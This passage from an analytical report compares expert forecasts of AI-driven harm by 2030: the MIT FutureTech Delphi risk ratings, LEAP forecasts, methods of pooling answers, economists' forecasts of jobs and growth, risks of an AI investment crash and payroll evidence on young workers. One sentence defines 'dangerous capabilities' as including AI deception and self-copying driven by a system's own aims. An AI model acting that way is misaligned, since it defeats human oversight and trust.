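Saeri and colleagues recruited their experts from 37 countries. They invited some directly, asked those people to nominate colleagues, and let others put themselves forward. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk.

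For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied. The top two levels looked like this for four of the ten:

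| Kind of harm | "Severe" | "Catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Up to 1 million | More than 1 million |
| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Infrastructure | Regional to national collapse | Continental to global collapse |
| Democracy | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

This scale is poorly suited to measuring destabilisation. The loss of a country's power grid or its democracy counts only as "severe", while a loss of $100 billion counts as "catastrophic", even though the United States has more than once absorbed a loss that large from a single hurricane. The study's best-known figures therefore include many outcomes at level 1 and leave out much of level 2. The "severe" figures don't isolate level 2 either, because that category starts at losses of $100 million. LEAP's questions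 covered levels 1 and 4, so neither panel produced a forecast for a national crisis or a war between great powers.

The five risks with the highest expected severity were these. The first three columns assume business as usual, with no new AI safeguards.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with "pragmatic mitigations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
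| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, hacking, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from misuse, an AI system's own aims or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing one another. The intervals show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, not how much individual experts disagreed or how far the panel might be from the truth.

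The last column gives the experts' estimates if governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimates for all 24 risks fell, but none fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Three of those five are in the table. The other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), which were not among the five most severe risks under business as usual. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half.

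The experts' comments suggest why inequality and power centralisation are hard to reduce with cheap remedies. One wrote that inequality is already entrenched, and that AI may destroy jobs in some sectors while enriching the systems' owners. Another said that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which strengthens them further. Technical safeguards on an AI model would do little about either problem. The threshing machines likewise caused harm through lost winter wages rather than through any fault in the machines. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different policies. Risks that started high also had more room to fall.

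Business as usual is a doubtful assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the panel's estimates as if the risks were independent, since they did not ask about the risks jointly and catastrophes tend to occur together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The categories also overlap; for example, a chatbot that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the overlap were complete, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single estimate, 21.5%. The panel's answers are compatible with any figure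 from 21.5% to 85%.

According to MIT's website for the study, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most risk-governance frameworks and would trigger mandatory measures. That is surely true if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but it is much less clear if it is a loss of $100 billion, and the published percentages don't separate the two.

### Why the lower threshold got the lower probability

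The two panels' estimates seem to contradict each other. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply a chance of about 16% by 2031 for an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone, by an earlier date and with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. Any event that kills a million people also meets LEAP's threshold, so if deaths were the only test, the Delphi figure should be much lower than LEAP's.

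But catastrophic harm in the Delphi study can mean a million deaths or $100 billion or the top level on any of eight other scales. Some of these are hard to observe. The top level for privacy is a "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy", and for harmful content it ranges from "societal breakdown" to a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust. An expert who thinks social media and AI will together ruin public trust by 2030 could give catastrophe a high probability without expecting anyone to die.

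MIT FutureTech's financial test is also looser than LEAP's, although both panels used $100 billion. LEAP's question required a single event. MIT FutureTech asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk over five years, so small losses can add up. For example, if we fill in the missing years evenly, LEAP's median expert forecasts for slow AI progress imply that Americans will report about $170 billion in cybercrime losses from 2026 to 2030. Only part of that would be due to AI, but an expert on MIT FutureTech's panel who counted all of it could fairly call it catastrophic. It would not count as a harm event under LEAP's rule.

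The scale also omits losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left the ceiling for "severe" at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no level to put it in. Some probably rounded up, since $50 billion is half the threshold for catastrophe but five times the ceiling for "severe".

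These differences in definition could explain the whole contradiction, but nobody can tell how much each one contributed without asking the same people both sets of questions.

### Combining many answers into one

The two teams also pooled their experts' answers differently. LEAP's published forecasts are medians: half the experts gave a higher answer and half a lower one. The Delphi figures are means, the sum of the answers divided by the number of experts. For rare events this choice can matter more than anything the experts know. Imagine ten experts, of whom eight put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, one at 30% and one at 70%. Four common methods give four very different results:

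| Method | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Median | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.5% |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest answers | 4.6% |
| Mean | 10.8% |

The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back into a probability. It gives more weight than the ordinary mean does to people who are confident that something won't happen.

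None of the four is simply correct. If each of the ten experts is equally likely to have the right picture of the world, the mean is the right summary, and one alarmed expert in ten is a good reason for alarm. The median protects against careless or extreme answers, but it would stay at 1% even if the last two experts were certain of disaster. A newspaper could accurately report the same ten answers as "experts see a one-in-nine chance of catastrophe" or "typical expert sees a 1% chance".

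The Delphi experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe, according to Saeri and colleagues. If a minority gave very high answers, the means would be above the medians, perhaps well above. The team has published its data, so anyone can check this. LEAP's summary has the opposite weakness, because a median of 1% doesn't show whether some experts said 20%. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) similarly criticises the Institute's summary of an earlier wave for losing the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the matter.

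Some organisations also adjust experts' forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) prints "calibrated" expert forecasts beside the plain medians for some of its questions. Others choose whose forecasts to combine. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between professional forecasters and AI programs, in which a team of the ten best programs finished only 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 programs finished 12.08 points behind.

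### Who was asked

Selecting forecasters works best when they have a track record, and nobody has one for AI catastrophes. A panel's organisers can still choose which community to ask, but communities' estimates differ enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes an older study in which 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to persuade one another. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

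Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel probably leans towards concern. Its members are specialists in AI risk, some of them volunteered, and each rated the dangers they work on. Nearly four-fifths live in Europe or North America. The team reasonably preferred specialists because generalists would struggle to compare 24 technical risks, but specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The team describes its results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows for a tenfold error, enough to turn 20% into 2%.

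LEAP's panel is broader, with economists and industry staff as well as policy specialists. Its superforecasters were more pessimistic than its experts about the harm event, so the usual pattern of experts being more pessimistic doesn't hold for smaller disasters. A good record on short-term questions doesn't guarantee accuracy here either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the questions from an earlier tournament that had been settled by mid-2025, and that both groups underestimated AI progress.

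### Rankings without probabilities

The most widely quoted survey of global dangers avoids these problems by not asking for probabilities. Each year the World Economic Forum asks leaders and specialists how severe they think various risks are, over two years and over ten, and ranks the results. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) names technological acceleration as one of four forces that will intensify disorder over the next decade.

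A ranking shows only which risks respondents consider worse than others. In the 2024 edition, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2034* ranks lack of economic opportunity sixth over two years but eleventh over ten. Respondents expected it to become slightly more severe, but they expected other risks to worsen more. If AI climbed from tenth place to first next year, people could have become more worried about AI or less worried about the nine risks previously above it. Such a ranking helps a government decide which risks to examine, but it can't be compared with a probability forecast of 1% or 20%, and no event could prove it wrong.

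### Does AI add risk, or is it merely present?

Another objection applies even to a perfectly worded forecast. Vasco Grilo raised it in a comment under Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post in which one of the Delphi team announced the results. Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. If they hardly changed, AI might be associated with the dangers without increasing them.

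By 2030 nearly all cyberattackers will probably use AI, as nearly all of them now use the internet. A 21% chance of a catastrophic attack involving AI would imply little added risk if the chance without AI were 20%, but a large increase if it were 2%. The Delphi experts didn't estimate the chance without AI, so their answers can't show how much risk AI adds.

LEAP gives a partial answer for level 4, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes from any cause as well as from AI. With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 15% from all causes and 10% from AI. With slow progress, the risk from AI was 2% and its share of the total was roughly 30%, which implies a total of about 7%. On these figures, rapid progress doubles the total risk, while the risk from other causes stays at around 5%. The experts therefore seem to believe that AI would add to the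 total risk, not just account for more of the existing risk. The calculation again mixes medians, so the totals are rough.

They also expect AI to prevent some deaths. In Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the median expert forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). Many respondents doubted that new treatments would make the difference in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these deaths high. Some feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, depriving poor countries of their usual way out of poverty. Lives saved in 2050 would also come too late to help stabilise societies by 2030.

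Comparing forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress still doesn't isolate what AI causes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls this a known flaw of conditional forecasts, since the people who use them usually want to know what the condition would cause. For example, AI may progress fastest if the United States and China are in an arms race. War would also be more likely then, but part of the added risk would come from the rivalry and would remain even if AI research stalled.

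## Forecasts of jobs, growth and financial crisis

Economists have come closer than either expert panel to forecasting a national crisis (level 2), because mass unemployment alone would count as one. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups how AI would affect the American economy: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

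The team collected the answers between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished it. Only two of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known names, such as Nobel laureates, that the team had tried to recruit. The economists who took part were younger and more European than those contacted, so the team gave extra weight to experienced and North American ones. This weighting can't correct for any difference in outlook between experts willing to spend eight hours on a survey and the rest.

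### Three speeds of progress

Every respondent read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
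- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days and outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerk, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios count AI as able to do something only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. They describe what AI can do, not how many companies use it, and the team reminded respondents that regulation or practical difficulties could delay its use.

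The average economist gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The other groups gave rapid progress similar chances, with superforecasters at 12.6%, AI experts (the company employees and policy researchers together) at 16.1% and the public at 18.1%. Respondents were estimating which description a panel of experts would choose as the best match, so titotal's distinction between a "rapid" verdict and rapid progress applies here too.

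The 14% may also be out of date. In February 2026 the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey, and its median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, compared with 10% in the main study. The two samples differ, so we can't be sure that opinion shifted.

### What economists expect for 2030

The table shows the median economist's forecasts for the United States. The brackets give the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the typical economist saw a one-in-ten chance of a result below the lower figure and the same chance of one above the higher figure.

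| Outcome | No scenario assumed | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of output, 2025–2029 | 2.5% (1.0–4.0%) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5%) |
| Labour force participation, start of 2030 | 61.0% (57.3–65.0%) | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% (54.7–62.3%) |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

Growth of 2.5% is barely above the average for 2021 to 2025, though it is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are near 2%. Even 3.3% would be good but not unprecedented. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, points out that the United States last had ten years of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001.

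These ranges show a typical economist's uncertainty and leave out most of the disagreement between economists. When Karger and colleagues pooled everyone's full forecasts, the 10th to 90th percentile range for participation under rapid progress widened to 53.1–64.4%, and the range for growth widened to 1.2–6.4%.

### Why participation can fall while unemployment hardly moves

The same job losses can raise the unemployment rate a lot or a little, depending on how many people who lose their jobs keep looking for work, because the rate leaves out those who stop. In a town of 1,000 adults where 590 work and 30 are looking for work, participation is 62% and unemployment is 30/620, or 4.8%. If AI eliminates 30 jobs and all 30 people look for new ones, unemployment doubles to 9.7% and participation stays at 62%. If all 30 give up looking, unemployment is 30/590, or 5.1%, and participation falls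 to 59%.

Participation also falls for harmless reasons, mainly retirement. The median economist expects it to drop from 62.6% in January 2025 to 61.5% even if AI progress is slow. The gap between the slow and rapid forecasts, 2.2 percentage points, is therefore a better measure of AI's effect. After accounting for the extra unemployment as well, 58.4% of adults would be in work in the slow scenario and 55.7% in the rapid one. In a country with about 270 million people aged 16 or over, that is a difference of about seven million workers.

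None of the median forecasts comes near the 10% unemployment of a national crisis, but the less likely outcomes do. The pooled forecasts of unemployment in 2030 have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points with no scenario assumed and 3.0 points under rapid progress. If they are normally distributed or moderately skewed towards high values, the chance of unemployment above 10% in 2030 is roughly 2–5% overall and 10% under rapid progress. These estimates include recessions from any cause. American history suggests a 4–8% chance of a long spell above 10% in a four-year period, and the overall estimate is no higher than that.

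The official unemployment rate could also fail to reflect a crisis, because it excludes people outside the labour force. If progress is rapid and labour-force participation falls to 54.7%, the bottom of the median economist's range, about 17 million more adults would be outside the labour force than at the 61.0% economists expect overall. If they all wanted jobs and were counted as unemployed, an official rate of 6% would rise to nearly 16%. That would be as serious as a national crisis unless most of them had left by choice. The median economist's answers imply a 1% to 2% chance of both rapid progress and participation this low, which is a tenth of the chance of rapid progress.

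Some experts think this kind of outcome is much more likely. In the LEAP version, a quarter of the computer scientists expected participation to be 45% or lower in 2030 if progress is rapid. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, which would meet the threshold directly if it lasted.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

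Two economists can differ because one expects more capable AI, or because they expect different things from the same AI. Suppose Ana gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects growth of 3% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Ben gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects 6% and 3%. Their overall forecasts are

Ana: 0.10 × 3% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.1%

Ben: 0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × 3% = 3.6%.

Ana and Ben disagree mostly about economics. Ben would still forecast 3.3% if Ana persuaded him that rapid progress is only 10% likely, but his forecast would fall to 2.2%, almost the same as hers, if he instead accepted her growth figures.

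Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to ask the same question about all the economists at once. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average, and the method splits it into four parts. The shares for 2030 were:

| Source of the spread | Growth | Participation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 85.2% | 81.0% |
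| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 11.6% | 15.3% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI accounts for roughly fifty times as much of the spread in growth forecasts as disagreement about how fast AI will improve. This contradicts Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. He had argued that forecasters broadly agree about the economics and disagree about the pace.

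The fifty-fold ratio is probably too high, because the team merged the slow and moderate scenarios to calculate it. If one economist were certain of slow progress and another of moderate progress, the method would treat the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Economists disagree a lot about how likely slow progress is. A quarter of them gave it a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart, so merging the scenarios can explain only a small part of the result.

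Respondents may also have pictured different AI systems when they read "rapid". Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but judge from the written explanations that most respondents pictured something similar. They also acknowledge that the sample may not include the most extreme views in the AI industry, and Cunningham's account may fit those views better.

The standard deviation of economists' growth forecasts rises from 1.5 points to 2.0 when they assume rapid AI progress. If the result holds, proof that AI is advancing quickly would make economists less certain and would not settle the argument about jobs.

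### How to get a low estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and Nobel laureate, in a 2024 paper on what AI would add to productivity over ten years. He multiplied three numbers:

1. AI could do or speed up about 20% of the work in the US economy, measured by value.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of that work within ten years.
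3. Where they did so, their costs would fall by about 14.4%.

The product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144, or 0.66% over the decade. That adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that doesn't come from extra workers or equipment. AI would take over less than 5% of all work in ten years, far too little to cause mass unemployment.

Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, but his result depends on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also started from estimates of which tasks an early chatbot model could do, but made different assumptions about adoption and profitability. Their estimate was 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's. If future systems could do 60% of all work, companies used them for half of that work and costs fell by 30%, Acemoglu's formula would give 9% over ten years. The formula also leaves out any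 speed-up in scientific research, which the economists in the survey considered AI's most promising contribution to growth.

A low productivity estimate doesn't mean jobs are safe. If a machine does a $20-an-hour job for $19 an hour, the worker loses the whole wage, while the company and its customers gain only $1 an hour to spend elsewhere. If the machine costs $5 an hour, they gain $15, and spending that money can create other jobs. Automation that saves a little money can therefore be worse for workers than automation that saves a lot, as long as there is still work that only people can do.

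Most economists in the survey gave a different reason for their modest forecasts. They expect AI to become capable but to be adopted slowly. Many compared it to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. Companies must reorganise their work before a new technology pays off, and power plants, chip factories and data centres take years to build. The median economist expects generative AI to assist with 10.1% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. Even under rapid progress, where AI can beat people at most tasks, the median forecast is only 24.2%.

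Bottlenecks limit the gains even for companies that adopt AI quickly. Suppose a new product takes 60 hours of computer work and 40 hours of physical testing. If AI cuts the computer work to 6 hours, the total falls from 100 hours to 46, so the company develops the product about twice as fast. Even if the computer work took no time, the testing would still take 40 hours, so development would be only two and a half times as fast.

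The forecast of slow adoption seems easier to challenge than the point about bottlenecks. AI runs on computers and internet connections that people already have, whereas electrification required new wiring and factory buildings. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents kept their forecasts too close to the past, because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question.

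### How wages could collapse

The most dramatic forecasts come from models in which machines can replace people at nearly everything. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who is on leave at Anthropic, has built several of these models.

Automation can raise wages as long as some necessary task still needs a person. If robots build houses but only people can inspect them, more houses mean more demand for inspectors, and inspectors' pay goes up. Once a machine can do the inspections too, nobody will pay a person more than the machine costs. If the machine costs $20 an hour, an inspector who used to earn $30 can earn at most $20. If the machine's cost halves every year, that limit falls to $2.50 after three years.

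The economy would boom at the same time. In one of Korinek's models, productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, and workers share in the gains only if governments redistribute them. The growth comes from a feedback loop in which machines produce more machines and do the research that improves them. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for such "explosive growth" and put its chance at about 50% by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They also list obstacles, including regulation and physical limits.

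No group in the survey expects anything like this by 2030. Under rapid progress, the median economist expects workers' share of national income to fall from 55.5% to 52%, but the typical household's real income to rise from about $80,600 in 2023 to $87,000. Korinek's mechanism requires machines that are cheaper than people at almost every task, and companies must also use them. Rapid progress by the end of 2030 would leave companies little time to adopt such machines. Individual occupations could meet both conditions much earlier. The resulting harm might not raise unemployment, because people can keep working for very low pay.

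### The economists' warning of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 Korinek, Cunningham, Ajay Agrawal and Erik Brynjolfsson published a short statement with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported close to 2,000. The signatories warn that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They see large-scale job displacement among the risks and big gains in living standards among the opportunities. They call for research and new institutions to steer AI towards complementing people.

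The warning has a ten-year horizon, gives no probabilities and sets no threshold for "large-scale", so it isn't a forecast of a crisis by 2030. Axios attributes its broad support partly to this vagueness. People who put the chance of mass displacement at 5% and at 80% could both sign it. Acemoglu signed it despite his low productivity estimate. He objects that the current focus on human-level AI amounts to a plan for displacing people from meaningful work. He also fears a faster repeat of robots' effect on manufacturing workers, according to China Daily's *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption* (2026).

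John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution replied that the signatories want governments to steer a technology before anyone knows what it will do, and that he is glad nobody steered the steam engine. He objects to the proposed remedy but accepts that AI might have large effects. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a repost from the newsletter Platformer, the Wall Street Journal had surveyed 16 leading economists a month earlier, and eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. The signatures are good evidence that many economists take a severe outcome seriously, but not that most expect one.

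### How an AI crash could cause a recession

The economy could also suffer because AI disappoints. Share prices and investment plans now assume very large future profits. If investors stopped believing in those profits, the damage would spread in several ways:

- **Investment:** technology companies would cancel data centres, so builders and equipment makers would lose orders.
- **Spending:** households with shares would feel poorer and buy less.
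- **Credit:** lenders with losses on AI projects would charge everyone more or lend less.
- **Forced sales:** funds that had bought shares with borrowed money would have to sell other assets to repay it, which would push those prices down too.

Five big American technology companies spent $448 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Epoch AI data cited by Karger and colleagues. That is about 1.5% of US output, so halving it would directly reduce output by up to 0.75%, depending on how much of the spending goes to imports. Analysts now expect the largest AI investors to spend more than $1 trillion in 2028, according to Antena 3's *Prăbușirea companiilor AI ar putea declanșa recesiunea globală*, a Romanian article on the Bank of England's July report. Halving spending at that level would reduce output by roughly twice as much.

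Some of the money also returns to the investor as sales. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker records $10 billion in sales paid for with its own money. When the investment stops, the AI company loses its funding and can no longer buy the chipmaker's products.

In July 2026 the Bank of England modelled a sharp fall in AI shares and found that it could reduce British output by as much as 2.2%, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). Antena 3 reported that about 36% of the damage would come through share prices and about half through bond markets. Debt therefore matters at least as much as share prices, and AI companies are borrowing much more. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the pace of AI investment as historically unprecedented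 and noted a substantial rise in borrowing to buy shares. It found little evidence so far that AI companies were crowding out other borrowers.

AI shares fell that same month, and investors who had borrowed heavily made the fall worse by selling. The disruption did not spread to core markets, but on 30 September the Bank warned of a possible "sharper correction", according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. It added that governments' borrowing costs could also rise, because investors are partly relying on AI for future economic growth. In its next half-yearly report, the Bank judged that risks had grown further, with the largest AI companies on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in the year. Major share indices had fallen by about 4–6% in three months, again with limited effects elsewhere (The Business Times' *Bank of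 England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

A 2.2% loss of output would be a recession but probably not a national crisis. US output fell almost twice as much in the Great Recession, and unemployment rose by about five points. If the same proportion held, a 2.2% loss would add two or three points to unemployment, leaving a country that started at 5% well below the threshold. The Bank also assumed a crash to get its figure and gave no probability for one. The United States is more exposed than Britain because AI companies make up about half the value of its main share index, the S&P 500.

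After the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares lost more than three-quarters of its value, yet US unemployment peaked at only 6.3%. The fall in house prices after 2006 did far more damage because banks and households had borrowed against the houses. An AI crash would be most likely to cause a national crisis if it made large lenders fail, or if it coincided with another shock such as a jump in energy prices. The Bank of England considers British banks strong enough to withstand such shocks, but it also thinks several risks have become more likely to occur together.

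Mass displacement requires AI to succeed, while a crash of this kind requires it to disappoint investors. Both could still happen together, as in the research firm Citrini's scenario for 2028, where job losses caused by successful AI bring down spending and credit. But both conditions are unlikely to hold at once, so a forecaster who gives each a 3% chance of causing a national crisis should put the chance of a crisis from either at close to 6%. News of slower AI progress would lower the risk from mass displacement and raise the risk from a crash.

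## What has happened so far to jobs and public order

If AI is going to cause mass unemployment by 2030, the first job losses may already be visible. Economists have looked for them mainly among young office workers, because the economy as a whole shows little sign of them. US unemployment was 4.1% in June 2026, barely higher than a year before. Among recent graduates (people aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree or higher), it was 5.7%, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The graduates' rate was 4.8% in June 2025, according to Money, a personal finance magazine. For decades graduates had lower unemployment than other workers, so their position has changed, but how much AI has contributed is disputed.

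### The payroll evidence

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how easily a language model could automate their tasks. Software developers and customer service staff are in the most exposed group, while many home health aides are in the least exposed.

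Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even the most exposed group grew by 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, 100 of them would have become 110. Instead they became 89:

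89 / 110 = 0.81, a shortfall of 19%.

Almost half of the 19% comes from growth in the less exposed occupations and very little comes from dismissals, so it is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, while young workers left those jobs at a lower rate. Workers aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations gained about 10%.

The shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in eleven months. More recent figures are mixed. According to ADP Research, the number of exposed jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds was down 4.3% on the year in June. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* put the July fall at 3%, the 34th monthly fall in a row. The October update of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* reports that young workers' losses are deepening, with faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34.

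These numbers are small next to a national crisis. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample in November 2022, and 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. If AI caused the entire 21-point difference between exposed and less exposed jobs, the missing jobs would come to

0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.9% of employment.

The national figure would probably be lower still, because ADP's clients have more exposed jobs than the average employer.

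### Interest rates, remote work or AI?

ChatGPT appeared eight months after US interest rates began to rise, and soon after the pandemic made remote work common. Higher rates or remote work could have reduced hiring in the same office jobs that AI affects. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations exposed to AI with less exposed ones that were similar in some other way, such as how strongly they respond to interest rates. The table shows how far employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell behind that in the least exposed group, in firms with records going back to 2018.

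| Similar in | Shortfall by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (simple comparison) | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost nothing here, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, are barely exposed to AI. But this measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and is based mostly on industries that make goods, so it may miss how interest rates affected office jobs.

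Remote work is a stronger rival explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), a copy of the KERA story, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. The New York Fed found that companies were less likely to hire new graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in new graduates' unemployment. This makes sense, because beginners probably learn less from colleagues on a screen. But remote work can't be the whole explanation, because young people's employment has also grown more slowly in AI-exposed jobs that must be done in person, such as those of bank tellers and receptionists. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent AI effect. When Brynjolfsson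 and colleagues applied a similar method to payrolls, the AI effect remained, so the disagreement seems to come from the data.

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most and is the hardest adjustment to interpret. If exposed jobs declined because the pandemic damaged students' learning, the lower estimate of about nine points is better. But if AI replaces graduates because it can do what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. With all three adjustments, the 95% range runs from a shortfall of 19 points to a gain of three.

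Some of the decline also reverses a pandemic boom. The most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the boom and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had returned them to their 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. This answers part of Deming's objection, because a simple return to normal would have stopped there.

Government records show a similar pattern and a similar problem of timing. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compared industries within states and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Hiring dropped immediately, but in September 2023 only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America, a research group. This suggests that few firms had replaced workers with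 AI by then, though some may have held back on hiring in anticipation. The Stanford dashboard attributes the earliest declines mainly to other causes because, with the fullest set of controls, the declines are not statistically significant until 2024.

The payroll figures may not describe the whole country either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in ADP's data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most on education, health and public administration.

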